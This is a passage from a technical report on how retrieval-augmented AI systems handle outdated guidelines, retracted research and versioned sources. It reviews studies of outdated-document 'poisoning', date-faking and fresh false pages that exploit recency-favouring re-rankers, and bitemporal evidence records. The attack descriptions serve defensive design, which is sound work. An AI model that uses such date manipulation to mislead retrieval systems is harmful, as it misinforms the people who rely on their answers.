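The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Adding it to the neutral version made another 19 of each model's answers wrong and corrected none. Developers have good reason to give such an instruction, since retrieval is meant to correct a model's outdated knowledge. All 12 models that Ahmed and colleagues tested without documents scored lower on recent medical reversals (61% to 90%) than on long-settled ones (88% to 100%).

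With the same instruction and a current document, six open models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, and the document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. This often-quoted range comes only from medical questions asked with the instruction in place. The models also followed outdated documents, when they should have followed only current ones.

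With both the label and the instruction, poisoning rates varied widely by subject:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. The larger models were more resistant in software but less resistant in medicine. They also ran a stress test on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, which answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without documents. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. The researchers don't state which prompt GPT-5.5 received for this test. The rate is close to those of the large open models when given the instruction, so it shouldn't be compared with the 30% and 37% from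 the neutral prompt. Outside medicine, GPT-5.5 lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

Asking a model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones as uncertain. When the models had to answer questions from documents they had flagged as superseded or uncertain, Llama still failed on 35 of 53 questions and Qwen on 36 of 49.

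Each document in these experiments was a single sentence giving a year and a recommendation. A real guideline also gives reasons, which may make it more persuasive, but it may carry a notice that a later edition has replaced it. The rates for real guidelines could therefore be higher or lower. Most of the models were open and dated from 2024, and the main comparison used about 50 questions per model.

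### Changing only the date

In 50 of the 317 cases, official sources show clearly when the old rule ended. Ahmed and colleagues used these to test whether models can tell when a document applies. Each model saw the same old document, question and two possible answers twice. Only the date of the question changed, from a day when the rule still applied to a day after it had ended. A model that handled this perfectly would choose the old answer the first time and the current answer the second time. The score is

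gap = share of old answers while the rule applied − share of old answers after it ended

A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
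| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly in only six or seven of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the rule ended, they switched in at least 47.

The low scores in the first column are partly due to the prompt, which contains only the document's date and today's date and doesn't indicate that the rule changed in between. A model that didn't learn about the change in training has no basis for altering its answer. If the prompt states the rule's end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

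An experiment on the models' internal workings supports this reading. When researchers copied a large model's internal representation of the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other, the model's preferred answer changed to match. Copying the representation of the document's own date had almost no effect. The parts of the model that contributed to the change were also active in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. Large models therefore seem able to use a period of validity if given one.

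Small models benefit much less, so a developer who uses one may do better to leave outdated text out of the packet. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 questions about values that software fixes had changed. The model got 95.4% right when the text gave only the current value, and 84.6% when the text also gave the old value and explained that the new one had replaced it. Yadav's company makes memory software for AI agents, and a model from the same family as the one tested judged the answers.

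### Outdated passages beside current ones

In the main experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, the outdated document appeared without a current version, whereas a real search often returns both. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *HoH*, using monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. When a fact changed from one month to the next, a program kept both versions of the sentence, and a language model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions and a collection of 219,463 documents. The experiments used 10,000 of the questions.

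The researchers first measured how often a search returned each kind of document among its top five results:

| Search method | Current document found | Outdated document found |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 word matching | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| BM25 with a penalty for age | 70.2% | 49.5% |

Without the penalty, the search found outdated documents slightly more often than current ones. The penalty removed almost half of the outdated documents, but it also reduced the share of current documents found by 17 percentage points. Embedding similarity can't make up for this. In a small test in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), statements that contradicted an earlier fact had an average similarity score of 0.81, and those that repeated it averaged 0.80.

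Ouyang and colleagues then compared the harm from outdated passages with the harm from irrelevant ones. For the results in the table below, each model read seven passages, one of which was current. Either the other six were all irrelevant, or five were irrelevant and one was outdated.

| Model | Correct, none outdated | Correct, one outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
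| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one at least tripled the rate of wrong answers, even though the current passage was still there. Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. Increasing their number from two to six lowered the largest model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The models tended to express uncertainty when a search found neither a current nor an outdated passage, but they often gave a confident wrong answer when it found only an outdated one.

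The prompt included today's date, the date each document last changed, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. These results therefore agree with the 50-case test, in which dates alone also had little effect.

Sorting the passages by date helped some models and hurt others. Llama 3.1 70B answered 86.2% of the questions correctly with the newest passage first and 73.2% with the newest last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the newest last, answering 60.4% correctly, compared with 37.9% with the newest first. A developer would have to retest the order whenever the model changed.

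All the outdated documents were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they resembled the current versions more closely than old pages on the open web usually do. This probably made it harder for the search to separate old versions from current ones. The models also date from 2024, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the percentages.

### Why the newest document can be the wrong choice

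Favouring recent documents does have some value. A common method multiplies or adds a weight that halves after a fixed period:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

If a document's weight halves every year, a two-year-old document has a weight of 0.25. In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025), a search by similarity alone never placed the newest relevant item in its top ten. Adding an age-based weight raised the success rate to 60% on a collection of software vulnerability records. The rate reached 100% on another collection, but only after the researchers tuned the weight to that collection.

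The formula does not account for whether anything has replaced the document. Northmoor's 2024 guideline loses three-quarters of its weight by 2026, although the wards still follow it, while a blog post from last week keeps almost all its weight. This may partly explain why the age penalty in *HoH* also pushed down current pages.

Preferring recent sources can also lead a model to the wrong law. When Prior and colleagues let models search the web, they found a marked bias towards newer provisions on questions that an older version governed, such as the one about the blood sample. Overall, web search improved results inconsistently. A system that first worked out the date of the events, and then searched only the versions in force on that date, did substantially better on all types of question. Two of the three sets of questions require an older version by design, so the test doesn't show how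 often lawyers need one.

#### What happens when the dates are wrong

Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. It takes the four best matches and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × s

Here r runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and s is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance and 0 otherwise.

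Suppose a collection covers 2014 to 2024 and neither Northmoor guideline has such wording. The 2019 edition matches the question slightly better, with a similarity of 0.86 against 0.84, but it scores only 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68, while the 2024 edition scores 0.42 + 0.50 = 0.92. If someone uploads the 2019 edition again and the file is dated 2024, its score rises to 0.93 and it ranks first.

The researchers tested the re-ranker on law and medicine with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, giving it one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, it lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but the resulting rates were still 53% to 61%. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1.0 to 4.0 points and one rose by 1.1, and none of these changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never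 selected the current document in any of the four subjects, which was worse than using similarity alone.

A page's stated date is easy to change. Most updates to web pages are small edits, such as typo corrections, that reset the "last updated" date without changing the substance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that website owners have long used this to rise in search results. They tested whether newer dates also raise a passage's rank when language models reorder search results. For each query, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then added invented dates, from 1926 for the first-ranked passage to 2025 for the last, and had the model rank them again.

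All seven models moved passages with recent dates up the ranking. The average passage moved by two to five places, and one moved by 95. The top ten became up to 4.78 years newer on average, a small shift compared with the 90 years that completely reversing the list would have produced. But an attacker needs to promote only one page, so occasional large jumps matter more than the average. In a second test, four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Dating the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025 reversed up to 25% of the choices on average. Both tests used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and larger models were generally less affected.

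An attacker may not have to lie about the date to benefit from a rule that prefers new pages. A false page published this morning is newer than a guideline from 2024, so the rule favours it. The rule would also favour a flood of new articles from a propaganda network over a careful report from the previous year.

#### The last mention and the last change

A system that records when it fetched each document is harder to mislead with false dates. But that record shows when the system read a statement, not when the statement became true. Yadav tested a memory system that stores values from documents and replaces the old value when a new one arrives. After each value had changed once, the system answered 98.5% of 130 questions correctly. When it then reread the old statements, as an agent might when it opens an old file, it treated them as new changes and restored the old values, and accuracy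 fell to 10.8%. An ordinary search that sorted results by newest mention scored 6.9%.

Yadav added a rule that a value the system had once retired could not come back just because it appeared again. This raised accuracy to 97.7%, but the rule would fail if someone really did restore the old value. Suppose Northmoor returned to a ten-day course in 2027. The system would read "ten", then "five", then "ten", exactly as it would if it had opened the 2019 guideline by mistake. The correct answer is ten if the hospital restored the longer course and five if the system opened the old guideline, so no program can get both right from the values and their order alone. The system also needs evidence that the hospital made a new decision, and this has to come from a source with authority over the guideline, since a planted page could contain a false announcement of a change.

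Yadav deliberately constructed the repeated readings and tested the added rule on the same cases where the system had failed. The experiment shows how a preference for the latest mention can fail, but not how often it does in practice.

Preferring newer documents is safest when the system compares only editions of the same document from the same verified publisher, and only those in force on the date in question. For example, if a publisher replaced its 2019 guideline in 2024, the system would use the 2024 edition for a patient today and the 2019 edition for a question about 2020. It would not replace either edition with a blog post just because the post is newer.

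### Retracted research

Journals sometimes retract articles, which means withdrawing them after publication, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. A retracted article keeps its original publication date, so a preference for newer documents won't remove it. Unlike a new guideline, a retraction also changes how the evidence should be judged in the past. If a journal retracts a 2020 study because its data were unreliable, the study was poor evidence even in 2020, although nobody may have known it.

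#### Whether models remember retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether journals had retracted them. The articles had attracted a great deal of attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models had a good chance of having learned about the retractions. But GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

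The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for a retraction notice in the text they were given instead of recalling what they had learned. A typical explanation for a wrong answer was that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. When the models did recognise a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. For instance, Gemma correctly identified a withdrawn paper on superconductivity but gave data fabrication as a reason, which doesn't match the journal's notice.

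Thelwall also gave the three models the full text of 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, and false alarms were rare. Across all three models, 55 answers wrongly reported a retraction and 48,977 correctly reported none, though in almost as many cases the models gave no usable answer. It is therefore worth checking when a model says an article has been retracted, but if the model doesn't mention a retraction, that is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

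A model also can't reliably tell from an article's content whether a journal should retract it. When Thelwall prompted Gemma to find clear errors in the articles' methods, it flagged some in at least 97% of the articles from each journal. Many of the errors he checked by hand were minor or imaginary.

Earlier tests of ChatGPT support the same conclusion. Thelwall and other colleagues gave ChatGPT 217 articles that journals had retracted or critics had questioned, and asked it to evaluate each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

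#### Whether research tools look them up

A tool that searches the web could check whether an article has been retracted instead of relying on its training data. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on ten of the most-cited retracted articles and five recently retracted ones. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

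| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles that appeared in topic overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
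| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The last three are products for researchers, so one would expect them to be the most reliable. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that they rely on databases that aren't updated often enough with new retractions. The figures for topic overviews may overstate how well some tools did, because a tool that failed to find a retracted article was counted as handling it correctly. Fifteen articles are also too few to rank the tools, and all the products may have changed since.

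MIT Technology Review ran a similar test in June 2025, with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and cited only five when the magazine repeated the test in August. The improvement suggests the main fault was missing retraction data rather than the model's judgement. But the second test used the same papers, so it doesn't show how well Consensus would handle others.

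Results also vary from one article to another. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay rephrased the title of a well-known retracted paper on mentoring in science as a question and put it to AI research tools. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction this time, as did Elicit's paper search and several general research tools. Others, including SciSpace and Undermind, summarised the study without mentioning the retraction.

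#### Copies without the notice

A clear label helps models recognise a retracted article. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and the models reported this correctly in eight of nine attempts when they had the full text. But a copy saved before the retraction has no such label. A copy of the *Cureus* article on bixonimania stored in 2025, for example, is genuine and unaltered, but nothing in it shows that the journal later withdrew the article. The system therefore has to look up the article in a retraction registry when it answers, even if it checked the article when it first stored it.

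How a system should handle a retracted article depends on the question. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that tools for reviewing scientific evidence should leave retracted articles out by default or clearly flag them, while a general chatbot may need them for questions about history or research methods. Explaining why a journal withdrew a famous study, for example, requires both the study and the retraction notice. If someone asks whether a treatment works, they need to know that the retracted study no longer counts as support.

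## Recording versions and periods of validity

A system can look up a retraction or a newer edition only if it has recorded exactly which text it used. It also needs to record when that text applied.

### Four dates

Suppose Northmoor Hospital published its current guideline on 15 January 2024 and the wards began to follow it on 1 February. An AI system fetched it on 10 March, and a new edition will replace it on 1 September 2027. The system needs all four dates:

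| Date | In this example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 15 January 2024 | Identifies the edition |
| Start of validity | 1 February 2024 | The first day on which the guideline applied |
| End of validity | 1 September 2027 | The first day on which it no longer applies |
| Retrieval | 10 March 2024 | Shows which state of the page the system read |

A system that records only the publication date would apply this guideline to a patient treated on 20 January 2024, when the wards still followed the 2019 edition. The gap between publication and taking effect can be much longer than two weeks. The collection of French tax law assembled for *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) includes articles that won't take effect until 2031.

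The end of validity is usually the hardest date to record because it depends on a later document. An empty field can mean either that the guideline still applies or that the system missed the later document. Recording the date of the last check makes an empty field more informative, as in "no replacement found as of 3 October 2026". *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes a storage system that treats any relation without stated dates as always valid. This default may suit fiction, but a missing end date for a drug guideline should prompt a search for a later edition.

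### When a rule applied and when the system knew

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) separates valid time, when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, when the database stored or changed it. A bitemporal database keeps both. When something changes, the program gives the old row an end date and adds a new row, so the old one remains available.

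The *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, is a convenient example. It began with a Supreme Court decision in June 1984 and ended in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Suppose a system stored the doctrine in March 2023 and learned of *Loper Bright* in July 2024. Its database now has three rows:

| Row | Statement | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Closed |
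|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Courts defer to the agency's reasonable reading | June 1984 | – | March 2023 | July 2024 |
| 2 | Courts defer to the agency's reasonable reading | June 1984 | June 2024 | July 2024 | – |
| 3 | Courts decide the statute's meaning themselves | June 2024 | – | July 2024 | – |

Each query needs two dates: w, the date the question is about, and k, the date whose state of knowledge matters. The program returns the rows that meet both conditions:

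valid from ≤ w < valid to

recorded ≤ k < closed

A dash counts as a date in the distant future. Because each period excludes its end date, only the new rule applies on the day of a change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same four timestamps for the memory of AI agents.

| Question | w | k | Row | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the law in 2020? | 2020 | Today | 2 | Courts deferred to the agency |
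| What is the law now? | Today | Today | 3 | Courts decide for themselves |
| What should a system last updated in May 2024 have said that month? | May 2024 | May 2024 | 1 | Courts defer to the agency |

The third answer was correct in May 2024. If the system had run until October without an update, it would still have found row 1, and its answer would have been wrong. It should have said "As of May 2024, courts defer to the agency", so that readers could see how old its information was.

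An auditor can use the recording dates to find out why an answer was wrong. If the system said in early July 2024 that courts still defer to agencies, and only recorded *Loper Bright* later that month, it was missing the document. If it gave the same answer in August, it had the document but failed to use it. If the database had simply replaced the old rule with the new one, the auditor couldn't tell which fault had occurred.

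The law in force when events happened generally governs a dispute about them, but newer provisions sometimes cover earlier events, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) therefore stores one interval for a text's formal validity and another for its applicability. For example, *Chevron* was the law in 2020, but a court ruling today on a regulation from 2020 would normally follow *Loper Bright*, which now governs how courts read statutes.

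### The evidence record

The rows hold statements, and each needs a link to a record of the document that supports it. The record for the *Chevron* opinion might look like this, with an invented hash and retrieval date:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The opinion's page on a law library's website | Fetching the text again |
| Version identifier | 467 U.S. 837 | Finding the same text elsewhere, here by volume and page of the official reports |
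| Content hash | 7c1e…04ab | Checking that the stored copy hasn't changed |
| Published | June 1984 | Identifying the edition |
| Valid from | June 1984 | Answering questions about past dates |
| Valid to | June 2024 | Answering questions about past dates |
| Retrieved | March 2023 | Showing what the system could have read |
| Status | Overruled | Warning the model and the reader |
| Replaced by | *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* | Finding the current rule |
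| Derivation | Original opinion, converted from PDF to text | Tracing copies and conversion errors |

In March 2023, the record's status was "in force" and its end-date and replacement fields were empty. In July 2024, the system created a new version of the record with both fields filled in and kept the old version.

The derivation field shows whether a text is an original, a translation, an excerpt or a restatement, and which record it came from. Without it, a system can't detect that two of its documents share an origin. The memory system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) stores each fact with the identifiers of its sources and a pointer to the fact it replaced, so a program can follow both links.

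A document often needs more than one period of validity. *Loper Bright* overruled the *Chevron* doctrine but left standing the part of the *Chevron* opinion that upheld a particular reading of the Clean Air Act. Marking the whole opinion "overruled" would therefore be wrong for the ruling on air pollution. It is better to attach periods of validity to statements and link several statements to one document.

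A system should record which version of a text it uses at the time of use, because working it out later is difficult. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) tried to identify which version of a law published legal answers had cited. For 2,520 citations in 2,013 answers, comparing the answer's wording with each version gave a different result from simply choosing the version in force on the day of the answer. For example, 116 answers matched by date to Vietnam's 2019 Labor Code actually quoted the repealed 2012 code. Some corrections were to earlier versions and others to later ones, so no simple adjustment to the date would have fixed them.

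### Existing version systems

Wikipedia saves every edit under its own number, and a link with that number leads to the page as it stood after that edit. Such a link identifies the wording well, but administrators can hide old revisions, and an old revision may display the current version of a shared template or image. Preprint servers also number the versions of a paper. A link without the number usually leads to the latest version, which may no longer contain the cited sentence. Neither system records whether a statement in the text still holds.

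Official databases of legislation come closest to what a retrieval system needs. Légifrance, the French government's legal database, gives each version of an article its own identifier, start date, end date and status, such as modified, repealed or not yet in force. Cymbler and colleagues used it to collect 32,436 versions of tax articles going back to 1938. One article on tax-exempt income has had 94 versions. The researchers also mention similar services in Switzerland, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg. In Brazil, compilers apply each amendment to the original law and produce a separate text for every date the law changed, but *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) notes that these texts are unofficial.

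These databases cover statutes, but a court ruling ended *Chevron* without changing the text of the 1984 opinion. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* also warns against confusing the date on which an official system recorded a rule with the date on which the rule took effect. It proposes a simple test for any legal retrieval system. Given a provision and a date, the system should return the text in force on that date or report that there was none. A system that returns the current text instead fails the test.

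Web archives are the main source of old versions of ordinary web pages. The Memento protocol lets a program search many archives at once. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) traces Memento from a technical proposal in 2009 to the protocol of 2013. A program sends a page's address and receives a TimeMap, a list of known snapshots with their dates and locations. The program can then choose the snapshot nearest to the date it needs.

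The snapshot nearest to a given date may still differ from the page on that date. To address this, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, compared the last snapshot before a date with the first one after it. If the two texts were nearly identical, they assumed the page had stayed the same in between. They used 19 archives to test 1,059,742 web links in scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. About 64% of the links had usable snapshots on both sides of the article's publication date, but only about 30% passed the test. The method can miss a page that changed and then changed back, but it gives a developer better grounds for trusting a snapshot than its date alone.

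#### Retraction registries

For research articles, the Retraction Watch database is the main registry. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, acquired the database and now maintains it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) describes four types of entry: retractions, expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements. A system's status field therefore needs more than "retracted" and "not retracted". Because a journal can reinstate an article, the system also has to store the date of each status.

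A registry works only if other databases copy from it correctly. According to *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024), many databases mark retractions inconsistently, so a developer should query the registry directly instead of relying on a search tool's label.

A registry can list a retraction only after the journal has decided on it. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024) found an average of 8.01 months between publication and retraction. *Two Decades of Scientific Misconduct in India* (2024) found that journals retracted 19.4% of the retracted articles it studied within six months of publication and 40.8% within a year. A system that checked each of those articles only once, a year after publication, would have missed about 59% of the retractions. Any delay in updating the registry would add to these times.

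### Retrieval that uses versions

Storing versions helps only if the search uses them. Cymbler and colleagues tested this with 209 questions about French tax law, each tied to a date. Their search index contains only the first, middle and last versions of each article. The search ranks articles by similarity, and these three versions are enough to find the right article because versions of an article resemble one another. A program then selects the version in force using only the date in the question, and gives that text to the model.

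| What the model received | Average accuracy of 11 models |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| Articles found by the search, in the version for the date | 98.3% |
| The right article, in the version for the date | 99.1% |

The scores in the first two rows are low largely because the researchers kept only questions that no model had answered correctly in advance, and in all but one case the current text lacked the answer. These scores therefore don't measure how often a search of current law fails on ordinary tax questions. The last two rows are more informative. Once the collection had dates, having to find the article lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Finding the article may be harder elsewhere, since 84% of these questions included its number.

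Software manuals have version numbers instead of periods in force. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) builds a graph that links each document to its versions and each version to the changes it introduced. A language model classifies each question as being about the content of a version, the list of versions or a change between them, and the system searches accordingly. VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of 100 questions about 34 technical documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG and 64% for GraphRAG, which links entities but not versions.

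VersionRAG correctly answered all 20 questions that named a version, while ordinary RAG correctly answered 55% of them. In a test of only ten questions, VersionRAG also found 60% of the changes that no changelog mentioned, while the other systems found at most 10%. With a small 8-billion-parameter model, VersionRAG scored only 55% overall, against 47% for ordinary RAG, so good records evidently don't make up for a model that misreads the question or the text.

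Rajah measured how much it helps to give the model a fact's period of validity along with the fact. On questions about time in long chat histories, the score rose from 0.496 to 0.881 when the prompt included the period. The stored facts were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the dates in the prompt. This agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that large models use an end date well when the prompt states it. Rajah developed the system and reports a single run, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

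### Dead, blocked and changed pages

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*, published in 2024, tested about a million web pages collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. In a separate sample, 11% of the reference links on Wikipedia were dead. The study counted a page as gone only when an error code showed that the page or its server no longer existed, so the true losses are probably higher.

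Links in fact-checks may be especially likely to break. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation in images and video, points out that platforms often remove the posts that fact-checkers examine. Links failed fastest just after the fact-check appeared. A verifier should therefore save a copy when it reaches its verdict, although some sites prevent this. Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive 87 official medical pages automatically and failed on 48.

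A page can also fail without an error code. Servers send the code 200 to report success, but they may send it with a login page, a bot check or an empty frame. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched the sources behind 6,156 pairs of claims and citations from AI answers that experts had checked in 2023. By October 2026, their condition was as follows:

| Result | Share of pairs |
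|---|---|
| Page gone | 11.0% |
| Blocked or failed with an error | 36.4% |
| Code 200, but no usable content | 12.2% |
| Usable content | 40.5% |

Among usable pages that had supported their claim in 2023, 5.8% no longer did. That figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had counted every response with HTTP status code 200 as a real page, because bot checks can return that code but don't support any claim. A language model assigned most of the labels. All the requests came from one location, so the results, especially the share of blocked pages, could differ elsewhere.

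Jones and colleagues reported a much higher rate of change. More than 75% of the links they could compare led to text that had changed since the article cited it. They counted any substantial change in the page's text over at least several years, while Zhang asked whether a three-year-old passage still supported one claim. A page can change substantially without affecting the sentence that supports a claim. A program that monitors pages for changes should therefore compare the passage it relied on, and use the whole page's hash only to decide whether that comparison is necessary.

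When a link is dead, a web archive can help show whether the page ever existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) classifies a dead address as stale if the Wayback Machine has a snapshot, and as invented by the model if it has none. The second label can be wrong, because some real pages were never archived. About 14% of the links that Jones and colleagues took from published articles had no snapshot in any of the 19 archives, although the people who cited those pages had seen nearly all of them.

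### Reopening past verdicts

When a source changes, the system has to find the verdicts that relied on it. It can do this with a dependency list that links each verdict to the evidence records behind it. The list should include every passage the model read, since a model may rely on one it doesn't cite. It should also follow the derivation field. For example, when the preprint server removed the bixonimania papers, a system would have needed to reopen verdicts that cited the *Cureus* article as well, because that article's mention of the disease came from one of the preprints.

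Much of the necessary data already exists for research articles. Crossref regularly searches Wikipedia for links to registered publications and logs the pages that contain them. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) combined this log with the Retraction Watch database to find pages that cite retracted work. A verifier could find which of its own verdicts cite retracted work in the same way. Rajah's system has a related function that lists the facts added to or withdrawn from the database since a given moment, so a program can process only the changes since its last run.

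Reopening a verdict means checking it again, and the result may stay the same. The right response depends on what happened to the source:

| What happened | What to do with the verdict | Possible notice to readers |
|---|---|---|
| The page changed, but not the relevant passage | Keep it and update the record | None |
| A new rule replaced the old one | Keep it for its original date and issue a new one for today | "Correct when published in 2022. The rule changed in June 2024." |
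| The journal retracted the study | Suspend it and look for other evidence | "This verdict relied on a study that the journal has retracted." |
| The page is gone or blocked | Keep it if the stored copy is sound, and try again later | "The source is no longer online. We hold a copy from March 2023." |

Confusing the last case with the others would produce many unfounded reports. In Zhang's data, a program that accepted every page returned with HTTP code 200 would have reported 274 sources as no longer supporting their claims. Of those reports, 217 (79%) would have been based on an error page, a bot check or an incomplete page.

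A dependency list can't trigger a recheck of a "not enough information" verdict, because the document that would change the verdict wasn't in the evidence. Only a new search can find that document, so the system needs to repeat the search on a schedule, even if none of the verdict's sources change.

#### How often to check

The best interval between checks depends on how often a subject changes. Suppose 1,000 verdicts each rest on a different hospital guideline, and 100 of those guidelines change each year at random times. With yearly checks, a change goes unnoticed for six months on average, so about 100 × 0.5 = 50 verdicts are out of date at any moment. With monthly checks, the average delay is half a month, and the number falls to 100 / 24 ≈ 4. Weekly checks would reduce it to about one but require more than four times as many checks as monthly ones.

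Many changes are predictable. French finance laws amend the tax code every year, so a system should check tax answers when such a law passes and again when it takes effect. For a legal doctrine, watching for new rulings from higher courts makes more sense than fetching the old opinion again. Looking up an article in a retraction registry is quick enough to do for every answer. Prices and office-holders need a fresh search each time, while a verdict about a medieval battle can go a year without a recheck. A system should also check a drug dose more often than a sports record that changes equally often, because an outdated dose can do more harm.

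A fact-checking website can add a notice to an old verdict, and a chatbot can add one when a user reopens a saved conversation, but neither notice will appear in a copy that someone has already pasted into an email. Every answer should therefore include the date the system last checked its sources, so that the date is copied with the text.

### Storage, copyright and deletion

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a bitemporal store only grows, because every update adds a row. For text, the extra storage is usually modest. The main French tax code has 3,696 articles in 21,040 versions, so a full history takes roughly six times the space of the current text. Processing the documents can cost more than storing them, but it doesn't have to. Huwiler and colleagues spent $0.17 and 25 minutes preparing their collection, compared with $6.67 and more than five hours for GraphRAG, because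 their program links the versions without using a language model to analyse every document in full.

Copyright may prevent a developer from sharing complete copies of news articles or paywalled studies, and sometimes from keeping them. Zhang's solution is to keep the fetched pages privately for audits and release only the addresses, labels and derived data. A developer who can't keep the full text could store its hash, the few sentences that decided the verdict and a link to an archived copy. The hash can confirm that a copy found later matches the original, but nobody can recover the text from the hash if no copy survives.

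Deletion requests conflict more directly with keeping a complete history. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand that their personal data be erased in certain circumstances. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, the delete command only closes a row and leaves its content in the database, which would not satisfy a valid erasure request. The system also needs a command that removes the text from every version, search index and backup.

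After an erasure, the developer can keep a stub with the record's number, the date and the reason for the deletion. If the text was short, the developer may have to delete the hash too, because someone could recover a telephone number, for example, by hashing all possible numbers and finding the match. The dependency list identifies the verdicts that relied on the deleted text. If no other source supports them, the system should withdraw them or state that nobody can check them any longer.

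## Machine-generated summaries that cite sources

An evidence record can mark a text as a restatement of other documents. A restatement that adds no observation of its own is a derivative summary. Most chatbot answers with links are derivative summaries, as are Google's AI Overviews and the articles in AI-written encyclopedias. Their links make them look well sourced, and a search may return them alongside the pages they restate.

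### What a summary is evidence of

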